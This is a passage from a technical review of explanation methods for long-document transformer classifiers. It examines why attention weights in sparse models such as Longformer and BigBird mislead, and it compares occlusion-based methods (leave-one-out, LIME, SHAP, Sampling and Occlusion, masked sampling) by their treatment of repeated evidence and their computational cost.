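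ModernBERT also weakens the argument that attention weights are available without extra computation. It uses Flash Attention, which, as *Clinical ModernBERT* explains, computes attention in blocks that fit into the processor's fastest memory. The method is fast largely because it never writes out the complete matrix of weights, so software that displays them has to compute them again in a slower way.

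A different family of models selects links by content. Reformer, an early example from 2020, uses hashing to find keys similar to each query and computes attention over those alone. Hugging Face's *Attention mechanisms* justifies this on the grounds that only the largest scores contribute usefully after the softmax. Some recent long-context language models apply the same principle, with a lightweight scoring step that picks a limited number of earlier tokens for each query. A missing link in such a model does carry some information, because the selection step rated that key poorly. But the rating is an estimate of the attention score, so it has the weaknesses of attention weights as a measure of importance, plus the errors of the estimate.

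### Complications that come from the pattern

**A missing link means that the head never compared the two positions.** A zero under sparsemax, by contrast, reflects a low score. Even without a link, one word may still have influenced the other through other positions. Suppose a Longformer processes a document in which a word at position 3,000 changes the meaning of a word at position 100. The two are far outside each other's windows, but information can travel from window to window, which takes twelve layers over this distance, or through the classification token, which takes two. The classification token attends to position 3,000 in one layer, and position 100 attends to the classification token in the next. A map of the attention matrix would show an empty cell for this pair of words in every layer.

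In BERT, every cell contains a positive number, so this particular misreading cannot arise.

**Each weight is relative to the positions that the pattern admits.** If $S_i$ is the set of positions that position $i$ may attend to, the softmax becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \in S_i}\exp(s_{im})}, \qquad j \in S_i ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score. Suppose that a query has only two words in its window, with scores of 2 and 1. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the window had also admitted a distant word with a score of 4, the weights would have been 0.84 for the distant word, 0.11 and 0.04. The word with 0.73 looks decisive only because its strongest competitor was out of range. Its weight is still 2.7 times that of the other word in the window, so comparisons within one row remain valid.

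Attention weights from different rows can't be compared directly, because the rows can have different numbers of keys. A word in the middle of a Longformer document divides its attention among 514 keys, and the classification token among up to 4,096. In a full-length document, a weight of 0.001 is therefore about half the average in the word's row but about four times the average in the classification token's row. Near either end of the document, part of the window falls outside the text, so words there have as little as half the usual number of keys and their weights are larger on average.

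The pattern also distorts any score that adds up the attention a token receives. In the classification version of BigBird, the global tokens are ordinary positions, and in Zaheer and colleagues' description of the computation they are the first two blocks of the text. Every query attends to them. If every head spread its attention evenly over the keys it may use, the weights would contain no information about the text. Yet in a document of 4,096 tokens, each of the first 128 would receive about 7.8 units of attention in total and each later token about 0.8 on average, so the opening would look ten times as important as the rest.

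**Longformer (Beltagy and colleagues) uses separate learned projections for local and global attention.** It uses $Q_s, K_s, V_s$ for the sliding windows and $Q_g, K_g, V_g$ when the global tokens attend to the text. A weight of 0.01 in the classification token's row multiplies a value vector computed with $V_g$, while the same weight in a word's row multiplies one computed with $V_s$. The two vectors can differ in length, so equal weights may stand for unequal contributions, which attention rollout does not account for.

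*CDLM* (2021) points out that Longformer's pretraining uses only local attention. The global projections start as copies of the local ones and change only when someone trains the model for a particular task. Beltagy and colleagues used 80 per cent of the partisanship dataset's 645 articles for training, so the model had about 516 articles from which to learn how the classification token should attend to a whole document. That token's row of attention weights is the one people most want to display, and it has the least training behind it, though this need not make the weights less faithful.

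According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Longformer* returns the two kinds of weights in separate arrays, `attentions` and `global_attentions`. With one global token and a window of 512, each row of `attentions` has 514 values. The value at index 0 is the weight on the global token, and the rest are weights on tokens at positions relative to the row's own token. Index 257 is the token's weight on itself, so index 300 refers to token 1,043 in the row for token 1,000 and to token 2,043 in the row for token 2,000. Averaging down the columns would therefore combine the weights of unrelated words.

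Some of the stored zeros are also placeholders rather than weights. Where a window contains a global token, the array has a zero in that position and the real weight is at the front of the row. For a token with global attention, all the weights on other tokens are zero, because the real ones are in `global_attentions`. A program written for BERT that looks up the classification token's row in `attentions` would therefore find no attention to any word in the document. The error is easy to fix once noticed, but averaging over many rows might hide it.

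**BigBird chooses its random links without regard to the text.** A given query block has about a 5 per cent chance of a random link to a particular distant block in a text of 4,096 tokens, and a 0.6 per cent chance in a text of 32,768. Without a link, the distant block gets no weight, even if its content would have scored higher than that of every randomly linked block. The absence of a link is therefore no evidence about the text. If the block is linked and gets a large weight, it scored well against the other keys available to that query.

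Hugging Face notes that its implementation does not support zero random blocks, so users can't simply turn the random links off. It also advises full attention for texts under 1,024 tokens, where the block pattern brings no benefit. Anyone who follows this advice will get two kinds of attention map from the same model, depending on the length of the document.

### Problems that the pattern makes worse

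Sparse patterns change how information from many tokens mixes at each position. Brunner and colleagues found that most of this mixing in BERT was local, and a window limits direct links to nearby tokens. But information from farther away has to pass through intermediate positions, and it mixes with their contents at every step.

Global tokens carry much of this long-range information. Beltagy and colleagues tested their importance on WikiHop, where the model has to combine facts from several documents to choose an answer. The question and the candidate answers were global. Accuracy was 73.8 per cent with the complete design, 72.2 per cent without the separate projections, and 65.5 per cent without either the projections or global attention. There is also a theoretical reason to expect heavy use of global tokens. Zaheer and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate any continuous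 function from sequences to sequences even if each position is linked only to itself and to one global token. In that design, all information that passes between words must go through the global token's vector.

This makes an ordinary word's weight on the classification token hard to interpret. After the first layer, the classification token's vector mixes information from the whole document, so highlighting can't assign the weight to a particular word. The ordinary positions then receive this mixture. By the last layer, the position of a word on the final page may hold information from the first page, so a large weight there could be a reason to highlight text on either page.

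Indirect routes can also be very long. Zaheer and colleagues consider finding, for each vector in a sequence of length $n$, the one farthest from it. Full attention can do this in a single layer, but any pattern whose number of links grows only roughly in proportion to $n$ needs nearly $n$ layers, assuming a widely used conjecture in complexity theory. Document classification is rarely like this task, but the result shows that a sparse model can need a long chain of steps for something that would appear in a single row of weights under full attention.

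With longer inputs, more sets of attention weights can produce the same output, though windows limit this effect. Longformer's value vectors have $d = 64$ numbers, like BERT's, so for a row of $k$ weights, Brunner and colleagues' formula, $k - d - 1$, guarantees $k - 65$ directions in which the weights can change without changing the output.

| Row of weights | $k$ | Directions, at least |
|---|---|---|
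| Word in a 512-token window | 512 | 447 |
| Global token reading 4,096 positions | 4,096 | 4,031 |

With full attention, every row in a document of this length would have at least 4,031 such directions, so the window is an improvement for ordinary words. It does not help with the classification token, whose row still has at least 4,031 such directions out of the 4,095 that keep the weights summing to one. Bhardwaj and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a head may be unable to produce most of these alternatives from its queries and keys.

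### The classification token's complete row

Someone who wants to highlight a document can avoid most of these complications by displaying only the classification token's attention row. If any attention weights in a sparse model should be shown as reasons, these are the best candidates. In Longformer, the classification token attends to every position in every layer, so its row has no missing or random links. Its weights are all normalized together and all come from the global projections. In the last layer, the row also feeds directly into the vector that decides the label.

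The remaining problems, which BERT also has, are blended positions, value vectors of different lengths, the residual path and non-unique weights. The sparse attention pattern affects these problems, but they would exist without it. Experiments are needed to show how much they matter for an actual highlight, and *Finding the Needle in a Haystack* (Bujel, Caines and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few.

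They fine-tuned Longformer to classify documents and took the classification token's global attention weights from the last layer. They then compared the words with the highest weights with those that people had marked as evidence, selecting the same proportion of words as was marked in the dataset, between 8 and 13 per cent. As a baseline, they gave every word a random score.

The documents came from three collections. The film reviews averaged 686 words, and Bujel and colleagues split the human marks into evidence for positive reviews and evidence for negative ones. The other two collections contained essays by learners of English. The exam essays averaged 441 words and the practice essays 213. Each essay was labelled with the writer's level, and the marked words were grammatical errors.

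They report two measures for the selected words. Token F1 combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the method selected). Mean average precision measures how high the marked words rank, regardless of the cut-off. Both run from 0 to 100 here, and higher is better.

| Measure and method | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Exam essays | Practice essays |
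|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1: random scores | 5.46 | 6.02 | 12.13 | 11.36 |
| Token F1: classification token's weights | 5.90 | 5.71 | 14.23 | 14.75 |
| Mean average precision: random scores | 8.46 | 9.90 | 15.91 | 16.68 |
| Mean average precision: classification token's weights | 7.85 | 9.03 | 14.67 | 13.76 |

On film reviews, attention weights had about the same F1 as random scores, and the difference was much smaller than the standard deviations of the attention F1 (2.2 and 3.6 points). On essays, the attention F1 was two to three points higher than that of random scores. In the ranking test, attention did slightly worse than random scores on all four datasets. Yet the classifier itself worked well, with an F1 of about 94.5 on film reviews.

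The low F1 values are partly due to the test. For example, negative reviews in the dataset of positive evidence have no marked words, so a method that always selects the top 8 per cent is always wrong on them. This lowers the scores of both methods, so it does not explain why attention failed to beat random selection.

Bujel and colleagues suspect that the normalisation is partly to blame. The weights must sum to one over the whole document, so only a few words can get high values. As evidence, they cite the low share of marked words that the method found. This explanation is not convincing for the selection they used, because the method selects a fixed percentage of words by rank, and dividing all the scores in a row by the same total does not change their rank. They acknowledge that a better cut-off would bring only some improvement, because the ranking itself is poor.

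#### Reading one sentence at a time

They then tried a model that never lets sentences mix before it weighs the words. RoBERTa processes each sentence separately, and a final attention layer combines the words of all the sentences. For each word vector $t_i$, this layer computes a score $\tilde a_i$ between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other words, and only then normalises:

$$a_i = \frac{\tilde a_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_m \tilde a_m^{\,\beta}}, \qquad c = \sum_i a_i t_i .$$

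The classifier takes $c$ as input, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. The explanation uses the scores $\tilde a_i$, so a document can have many highlighted words or none.

Training uses only document labels. An extra penalty pushes the top few per cent of scores towards the document's label (1 or 0) and all other scores towards zero. An earlier version adjusted only the highest and lowest score in each document. This worked for single sentences, but in long documents only about 5 per cent of the words ever received a training signal, and nearly all scores stayed close to 1.

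Bujel and colleagues also put the new scoring layer on top of Longformer, which helps separate the effect of the layer from the effect of reading sentence by sentence.

| Measure and method | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Exam essays | Practice essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1: Longformer, classification token's weights | 5.90 | 5.71 | 14.23 | 14.75 |
| Token F1: Longformer with the scoring layer | 14.13 | 19.62 | 22.23 | 19.11 |
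| Token F1: sentence by sentence | 25.46 | 27.27 | 21.08 | 20.44 |
| Document F1: Longformer, classification token's weights | 94.42 | 94.60 | 89.29 | 94.39 |
| Document F1: sentence by sentence | 91.85 | 90.82 | 81.32 | 89.07 |

The scoring layer more than doubled Longformer's F1 on film reviews, so Longformer's word vectors contained information about which words people would mark that the classification token's weights did not show. Reading sentence by sentence gave another large gain on film reviews but made little difference on essays. The gain fits the blending explanation, since a word's vector can then contain information only from its own sentence. Essays may have benefited less because grammatical errors are usually visible within a few words.

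The sentence-wise model gave better highlights but classified documents less accurately than the Longformer classifier. Its document F1 was 2.6 and 3.8 points lower on the film reviews, 8.0 lower on the exam essays and 5.3 lower on the practice essays. Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder had shown a similar trade-off. Someone who needs the most accurate classifier would therefore still have to explain a model that mixes words across the whole document.

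It is also unclear how much of the attention weights' poor result comes from the sparse pattern, because the study did not test a full-attention model on the same long documents. The length of the documents alone could be responsible. Bujel and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention in standard transformers did locate human-annotated evidence, but that work used other data and mostly shorter texts.

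They state that they measured plausibility and not faithfulness. Longformer may have relied on words that nobody marked. A classifier of learners' essays could recognise beginners by their simple vocabulary, in which case a faithful explanation would highlight correct words and score badly for plausibility. The training penalty also teaches the scoring layer to mark only a few words, so its highlights look like human ones whether or not the label depends on those words. The sentence-wise design guarantees that a sentence can influence the label only through the weights on its own words, so setting those weights to zero and rescaling the rest has exactly the same effect as deleting the sentence. In Longformer, setting the classification token's last-layer weights on a sentence to zero does not remove what the sentence has already passed to other positions, so measuring the sentence's full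 effect requires removing it from the input.

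## Occlusion: removing text and measuring the change

Occlusion removes text from the input, so no information from a deleted sentence can reach the classification token through a window, a global token, a random link or the residual path.

The main argument for occlusion is that it directly tests whether a highlighted word affects the prediction, by comparing the model's predictions with and without that word. The comparison assumes that whatever replaces the word has no effect of its own. According to Hase and colleagues, if a single trained model's confidence falls after such a replacement, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Occlusion also needs only the model's outputs, so it works regardless of which attention links a model computes. The same procedure applies to BERT, Longformer, a random forest or a commercial classifier whose internals are secret.

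### From image patches to words

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion on an image classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether the network recognised the object in a picture or relied on the object's surroundings, they slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face covered and the ball visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

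In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the prediction was most sensitive to the wheel. Highlighting the strongest internal response would therefore have marked the wrong part, and highlighting the largest attention weights carries the same risk.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to words. They erased one word at a time from film review sentences and measured how much worse three recurrent networks predicted the correct label. If $S = -\log P$ is the loss on the full sentence and $S_{\setminus w}$ the loss without word $w$, the importance of the word is

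$$I(w) = \frac{S_{\setminus w} - S}{S} .$$

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but this version fits the paper's scores. The average score for "masterpiece" was 104 in a bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in a plain recurrent network, which was also less accurate.

Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One negative review called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, and erasing "revelatory" cut the LSTM's loss by 90 per cent. Li and colleagues used such cases to find what causes a model's errors. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against a label.

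Dividing by $S$ inflates the score wherever the model was already nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 scores 0.3. Leave-one-out in its simplest form uses the plain difference. In the notation for comprehensiveness, the score of token $i$ is

$$m(x)_j - m(x \setminus i)_j ,$$

which is the comprehensiveness of an explanation that selects only that token. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n + 1$ runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each removal.

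*Explaining by Removing* (2020) found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. It describes each method by how it removes features, which output it observes, and how it turns the results into scores. Leave-one-out scores features in the simplest way, by removing each one on its own, and this causes its main weakness.

### Repeated evidence and joint evidence

Suppose a hospital note contains the word "pneumonia" on the first page and the abbreviation "PNA" on the last. A classifier gives the diagnosis a probability of 1 if it finds at least one of these terms, and 0 otherwise. Removing either term alone doesn't change the probability, because the other is still there. Occlusion therefore gives both terms a score of 0, even though the prediction depends only on them.

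Occlusion has the opposite problem when a classifier needs both mentions. Removing either one drops the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, even though the probability can fall by only 1.

Leave-one-out scores of zero could mislead an auditor. If a biography contains both "Ms." and "she", and either is enough to shift the classifier, removing each word separately can leave the output unchanged. The auditor would have to remove all the gender words together to detect their effect.

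One remedy is to hide many words at once, at random. Each word is masked independently with probability $P$, the masking rate, and the process is repeated many times. A word's score is the model's average output when the word was visible minus the average when it was hidden. In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) apply this method to blocks of text in long medical documents and call it the Masked Sampling Procedure.

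With the lenient classifier, hiding "pneumonia" matters only in trials that also hide "PNA", so each word scores $P$. If the note has $m$ mentions, hiding one matters only when the other $m - 1$ are also hidden, so each scores $P^{m-1}$. With the strict classifier, hiding one of the two words matters only if the other is still visible, so each scores $1 - P$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a text, one starts with no words, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each raises the output. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. With the lenient classifier, only the first mention added raises the output. Each of $m$ mentions comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets $1/m$. With the strict classifier, only the second of the two mentions raises the output, so each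 gets one half.

| Score of each mention | Leave-one-out | Random hiding, P = 0.1 | Random hiding, P = 0.5 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of 2 mentions suffices | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of 3 mentions suffices | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Any of 5 mentions suffices | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Both of 2 mentions needed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of these numbers is a mistake, because they measure different things:

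- Leave-one-out measures what happens if this word alone disappears and the rest of the text stays as it is.
- Random hiding measures the average effect of hiding the word when a share $P$ of the other words is missing too.
- A Shapley value is the word's share of the whole difference between the output on the full text and the output on an empty one.

Averaging the random-hiding score over all rates $P$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. For $m$ repeated mentions, for example, this average is $\int_0^1 P^{m-1}\,dP = 1/m$.

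Shapley values handle repetition best, but they are 0.5 for both classifiers when the note has two mentions, so they do not show whether removing one mention would change the prediction. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases. Random hiding at $P = 0.1$ does too, but a score of 0.0001 for five mentions would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

Li and colleagues proposed a different remedy: searching for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, using a search trained by reinforcement learning. The smallest set is both mentions for the lenient classifier and either mention alone for the strict one.

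### LIME: a linear model of the classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For a text, it works as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the text.
2. Make thousands of altered copies. For each copy, draw at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
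5. Choose a small number of words, such as ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from their presence or absence.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 ,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on copy $z$ and $g(z')$ is the linear model's prediction from the list of words present. The coefficients of $g$ are the importance scores. Each describes how much the output rises, on average, when the word is present in texts similar to the original.

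LIME gives more weight to copies that have lost few words, which moves its scores towards those of leave-one-out. In the pneumonia example, equal weights would give each mention a score of about 0.5 with either classifier. LIME's weighting lowers that score with the lenient classifier and raises it with the strict one.

If the note had used the word "pneumonia" twice, LIME would have removed both occurrences together. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that if a model only checks whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0, so repeating the word causes no problem. However, "pneumonia" gets a single score even if one passage reports the disease and another rules it out. ELI5, a software library that includes LIME, has an option to treat the same word differently depending on its position.

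Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME on classifiers where they knew which words mattered. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words on average. Repeatedly removing the most influential word worked much less well on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. The problem with leave-one-out therefore also occurs in trained models, though these were far simpler than a transformer and ignored word order.

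LIME also exposed a classifier that only appeared to work well. The classifier told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent on websites about the two subjects.

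LIME's weak point is its linear model. *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the original text. Phrases such as "not dull" are one source of this non-linearity.

### SHAP: Shapley values for a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice. They listed three properties that additive scores should have. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, a feature missing from the input should score zero, and a feature's score should not fall when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same, whatever other features are present. Only Shapley values have all three. With $F$ the set of all words and $f(S)$ the output when only the words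 in $S$ are available,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big] .$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$ in a random order. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words, which takes over a million runs for a text of 20 words.

Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets. It fits a linear model, as LIME does, but gives each copy that keeps $k$ of $M$ words the weight

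$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)} .$$

Copies with nearly all or nearly none of the words count most. For a text of ten words, a copy that lacks one word gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that lacks five gets 0.0014. The weights for the full and the empty text are infinite, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. The choice of weights affects the explanation as well as efficiency. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects among the features in significantly different ways.

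Lundberg and Lee also compared the scores with people's judgments. One of their invented models gives a sickness score of 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, since removing one raises the score from 2 to 5. In the Shapley calculation, a symptom adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 1. People who had read a description of the model assigned credit much closer to the Shapley values than to LIME's scores. This supports Shapley values as a fair division of credit when the rule is known, but it doesn't show that people understand a text classifier better with them.

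### Sampling and Occlusion: changing the neighbours

In the invented scores for "The film was not dull", removing "dull" lowered the positive score by 0.57, so leave-one-out treats the word as positive. That is correct for this sentence, because "not dull" is praise. But the score does not show that "dull" is positive only in combination with "not".

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, wanted explanations to show such combinations. Their solution, Sampling and Occlusion, scores words and longer phrases separately and tries to make each score independent of the surrounding words. To score a phrase $p$, a language model first samples new words for the positions next to it. The classifier then processes the resulting text twice, once with $p$ and once with padding in its place. After repeating this for $K$ sampled contexts, the method averages the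 differences:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(\text{context}_k,\ p) - s(\text{context}_k,\ \text{no } p)\big] .$$

In most sampled contexts, "dull" would pull the prediction towards "negative", while the phrase "not dull" would pull it towards "positive". Displaying both scores shows the reversal.

Jin and colleagues sampled 20 contexts of ten neighbouring words. They compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model trained on the same task, and phrase scores with people's ratings of the phrases. For BERT on film review sentences, leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.22 for words and 0.41 for phrases, while Sampling and Occlusion scores had correlations of 0.63 and 0.66. The advantage of Sampling and Occlusion was much smaller on the task of identifying the relation between two names, where the correlation for words was 0.80, compared with 0.76 for leave-one-out.

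Neither comparison measures faithfulness to a single prediction. The comparisons use the linear model's coefficients, which reflect what a word usually indicates, and people's judgements of a phrase. A method that averages over many contexts has an advantage on both tests, because it too estimates a word's usual effect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains a single prediction in terms of the model's general behaviour.

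In the pneumonia example, Sampling and Occlusion doesn't solve the problem of repetition, because it changes only the words near "pneumonia" and leaves "PNA" on the last page. Both mentions still score 0 with the lenient classifier and 1 with the strict one. If the two mentions were close together, sampling around one would often remove the other, and the scores would move away from 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues expect Shapley values inside the method to help with longer texts that contain such distant evidence. Stremmel and colleagues add that a good language model will often sample words similar to the original ones, in which case the context hardly changes.

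### How many runs each method needs

The table shows the number of classifier runs for one prediction on a document of 4,096 tokens, divided into 410 blocks of about ten tokens. The times assume that each run takes 50 milliseconds and that the runs happen one after another.

| Method | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 411 | 21 seconds |
| LIME, with ELI5's default | 5,000 | 4 minutes |
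| Sampling and Occlusion, 20 contexts per block | 16,400 | 14 minutes |
| Kernel SHAP, 50,000 samples | 50,000 | 42 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | about 10¹²³ | not feasible |

The Kernel SHAP figure is the number of samples Lundberg and Lee used for images of handwritten digits, and a user could choose fewer. Ribeiro and his co-authors used 15,000 samples for LIME in their experiments, three times the default here. Sampling and Occlusion also has to run its language model. Processing many copies at once shortens all these times, but leave-one-out over single tokens would still need ten times as many runs as leave-one-out over blocks.

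### What to remove at once

The user first has to decide what counts as one piece of text. *Grad-CAM* (2016) covered parts of a picture with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35, judging by eye that it gave a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. With text, the choice of piece also determines which kinds of dependence the scores can reveal.

**Subwords** are the model's own units, but the model may still recognise a word after one of its subwords is removed. If a tokeniser splits "pneumonia" into "pneu" and "monia", and either piece is enough to recognise the word, both score near zero. This is the problem of repeated evidence within a single word. Stremmel and colleagues also point out that pieces of words often have no clinical meaning.

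Scores for **words** are easier to read, but "atrial" and "fibrillation" get separate scores even though they name the diagnosis only together. Removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a short function word may get a larger score than the word it modifies.

Removing whole **phrases** keeps such pairs together but doesn't show which word in the phrase mattered. The number of contiguous phrases also grows quickly, from 210 in a text of 20 words to 8.4 million in one of 4,096 words. Jin and colleagues reduced the number by using only the phrases in each sentence's grammatical structure. Blocks of fixed length are simpler, but they may split the evidence between two blocks.

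Removing whole **sentences** leaves the remaining text grammatical and takes few model runs. However, a sentence such as "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" may contain a strong reason for each label. If the two effects cancel, the sentence scores zero, the same as an irrelevant sentence.

Removing larger units also removes more repeated evidence at once. If "pneumonia" and "PNA" were in the same paragraph, removing the paragraph would reveal a dependence that word-by-word removal misses. With time for several passes, one could start with paragraphs and then examine the important ones in smaller pieces, though the first pass would wrongly discard a paragraph whose evidence also appears elsewhere.

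### Dependence without a mechanism

Occlusion shows that a prediction depended on some text, but not how the model used it. Two classifiers that return the same outputs for every altered copy get the same scores, even if one carries "not" to "dull" through a local window and the other carries it through the classification token. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a related experiment in which researchers erase a concept from a model's internal vectors and observe which behaviour deteriorates. This experiment captures so little detail that a causal model with only three variables can represent it. Occluding the input captures even less, because it doesn't single out a part of the network.

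How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. A patient who wants to know whether a diagnosis rested on one sentence in the notes needs to know what happens to the diagnosis without that sentence, and the route through the network is irrelevant. An engineer who wants to repair the classifier, or predict how it will behave on a new kind of document, has more reason to care about the route. Finding the route requires intervening inside the model, as Draye and colleagues did to trace circuits.

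## Masked sampling for long documents

Stremmel and colleagues developed the Masked Sampling Procedure (MSP) to explain a BigBird model that predicts diagnoses from medical records of up to 32,768 tokens. They pretrained the model on about 5.5 million patient charts from the American health-care company Optum, then trained it on 640,000 labelled charts to recognise 85 conditions. Its average precision was 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the best alternative they tried on the charts, a convolutional network.

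They decided against using the model's attention weights as explanations because Jain and Wallace had criticized the practice, and because BigBird doesn't compute attention between every pair of tokens and splits words into fragments. They wanted scores for longer pieces of text, and a method that would still be practical to run on a whole chart.

### How the procedure works

MSP hides random blocks of text at a masking rate $P$. It scores each block for a label by subtracting the label's average probability when the block is hidden from its average probability when the block is visible. Stremmel and colleagues split each document into ten-token blocks and replaced the tokens in hidden blocks with mask tokens. They ran the classifier $N$ times, starting from the original text each time, and used the same runs to score every block for every label.

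Here is an invented example with three blocks and six runs. Block A contains the word "pneumonia", and the label is pneumonia.

| Blocks hidden | Probability of the label |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.88 |
| C | 0.86 |
| A and B | 0.49 |
| A and C | 0.45 |
| B and C | 0.83 |

The average is 0.86 in the three runs that show A and 0.48 in the three that hide it, so A scores 0.38. The same calculation gives B a score of −0.13, which wrongly suggests that B is evidence against pneumonia. Hiding B never raises the probability in this example. B's score is negative because A is hidden, by chance, in two of the three runs that show B and in only one of the three that hide B.

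With enough runs, such coincidences even out, and the difference in means equals the coefficient of a linear regression. Let $z_b$ be 1 if block $b$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $f$ be the classifier's output. When the masks are independent, each block's coefficient in a regression of $f$ on all the $z$'s depends only on that block:

$$\beta_b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z_b)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_b)} = \frac{P(1-P)\,\big(E[f \mid z_b = 1] - E[f \mid z_b = 0]\big)}{P(1-P)} .$$

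The factor $P(1-P)$ cancels, leaving the difference that MSP computes. MSP is therefore closely related to LIME, though it weights all altered copies equally and scores every block.

In a small sample, the regression can be much more accurate than the difference in means, because it accounts for which other blocks were missing. Fitted to the six runs above, it gives scores of 0.40 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.05 for C. Once the runs are done, fitting the regression takes almost no extra computation, but it requires clearly more runs than blocks. A document of 32,768 tokens has 3,277 blocks, so 1,000 runs would not be enough without further assumptions, such as that most blocks have no effect.

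### The significance test

MSP also gives each block a p-value. The stated null hypothesis is that the blocks MSP ranks as important are no more important to the label than randomly sampled blocks. Rejecting it means a block matters more than a typical block in the same document, which may be easy to satisfy if most of the document is irrelevant.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't fit this hypothesis. It draws many random samples from the runs that hid the block and computes the average fall in probability for each. It then returns the share of these averages that exceed the average fall over all runs. For a block that matters, nearly all the sample averages would exceed the overall one, so the p-value would be close to 1. Yet Stremmel and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for their five examples of important blocks. Counting the averages that do not exceed the overall one would give a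 sensible test and agree with those values, so the error may be only in the printed version.

The pseudocode contains a second slip. The main algorithm already stores falls in probability, but the test then subtracts them from the full-text probability again. According to Optum's *long-medical-document-lms* (2022), the public repository for the method, its first release contains the code used for the experiments. Anyone relying on the p-values should check the test there.

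A corrected test would still need to account for the number of blocks. A document with 143 blocks would produce about seven p-values below 0.05 for each label even if all blocks mattered equally.

### What it costs

Stremmel and colleagues choose the number of runs so that MSP hides each block about $J$ times. Each run hides a given block with probability $P$, so this takes $J/P$ runs, or 1,000 for $J = 100$ and $P = 0.1$, regardless of the document's length. Sampling and Occlusion treats each block separately, so its number of runs grows with the number of blocks.

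The table compares the methods for blocks of ten tokens. It assumes 100 sampled contexts per block for Sampling and Occlusion, with two runs per context, and $J = 100$ for MSP.

| Length in tokens | Leave-one-out | Sampling and Occlusion | MSP, P = 0.1 | MSP, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 4,096 | 411 | 82,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 32,768 | 3,278 | 655,400 | 1,000 | 200 |

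Stremmel and colleagues did not compare MSP with leave-one-out, which takes less compute than MSP at $P = 0.1$ for any document under about 10,000 tokens. More than three quarters of Optum's charts are shorter than that. For those charts, leave-one-out is faster, and the reason to prefer MSP at this setting is that it handles repeated evidence better.

They timed both methods on 20 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from intensive-care patients in Boston. The median summary in the collection has 1,430 tokens. Sampling and Occlusion took an average of 17.8 hours per summary. MSP took 53 minutes at $P = 0.1$ and 11 minutes at $P = 0.5$, which makes it about 20 and 100 times faster. Sampling and Occlusion would have been faster with the 20 contexts that Jin and colleagues used. If its time is proportional to the number of contexts, it would have taken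 about 3.6 hours per summary, four times as long as MSP at $P = 0.1$.

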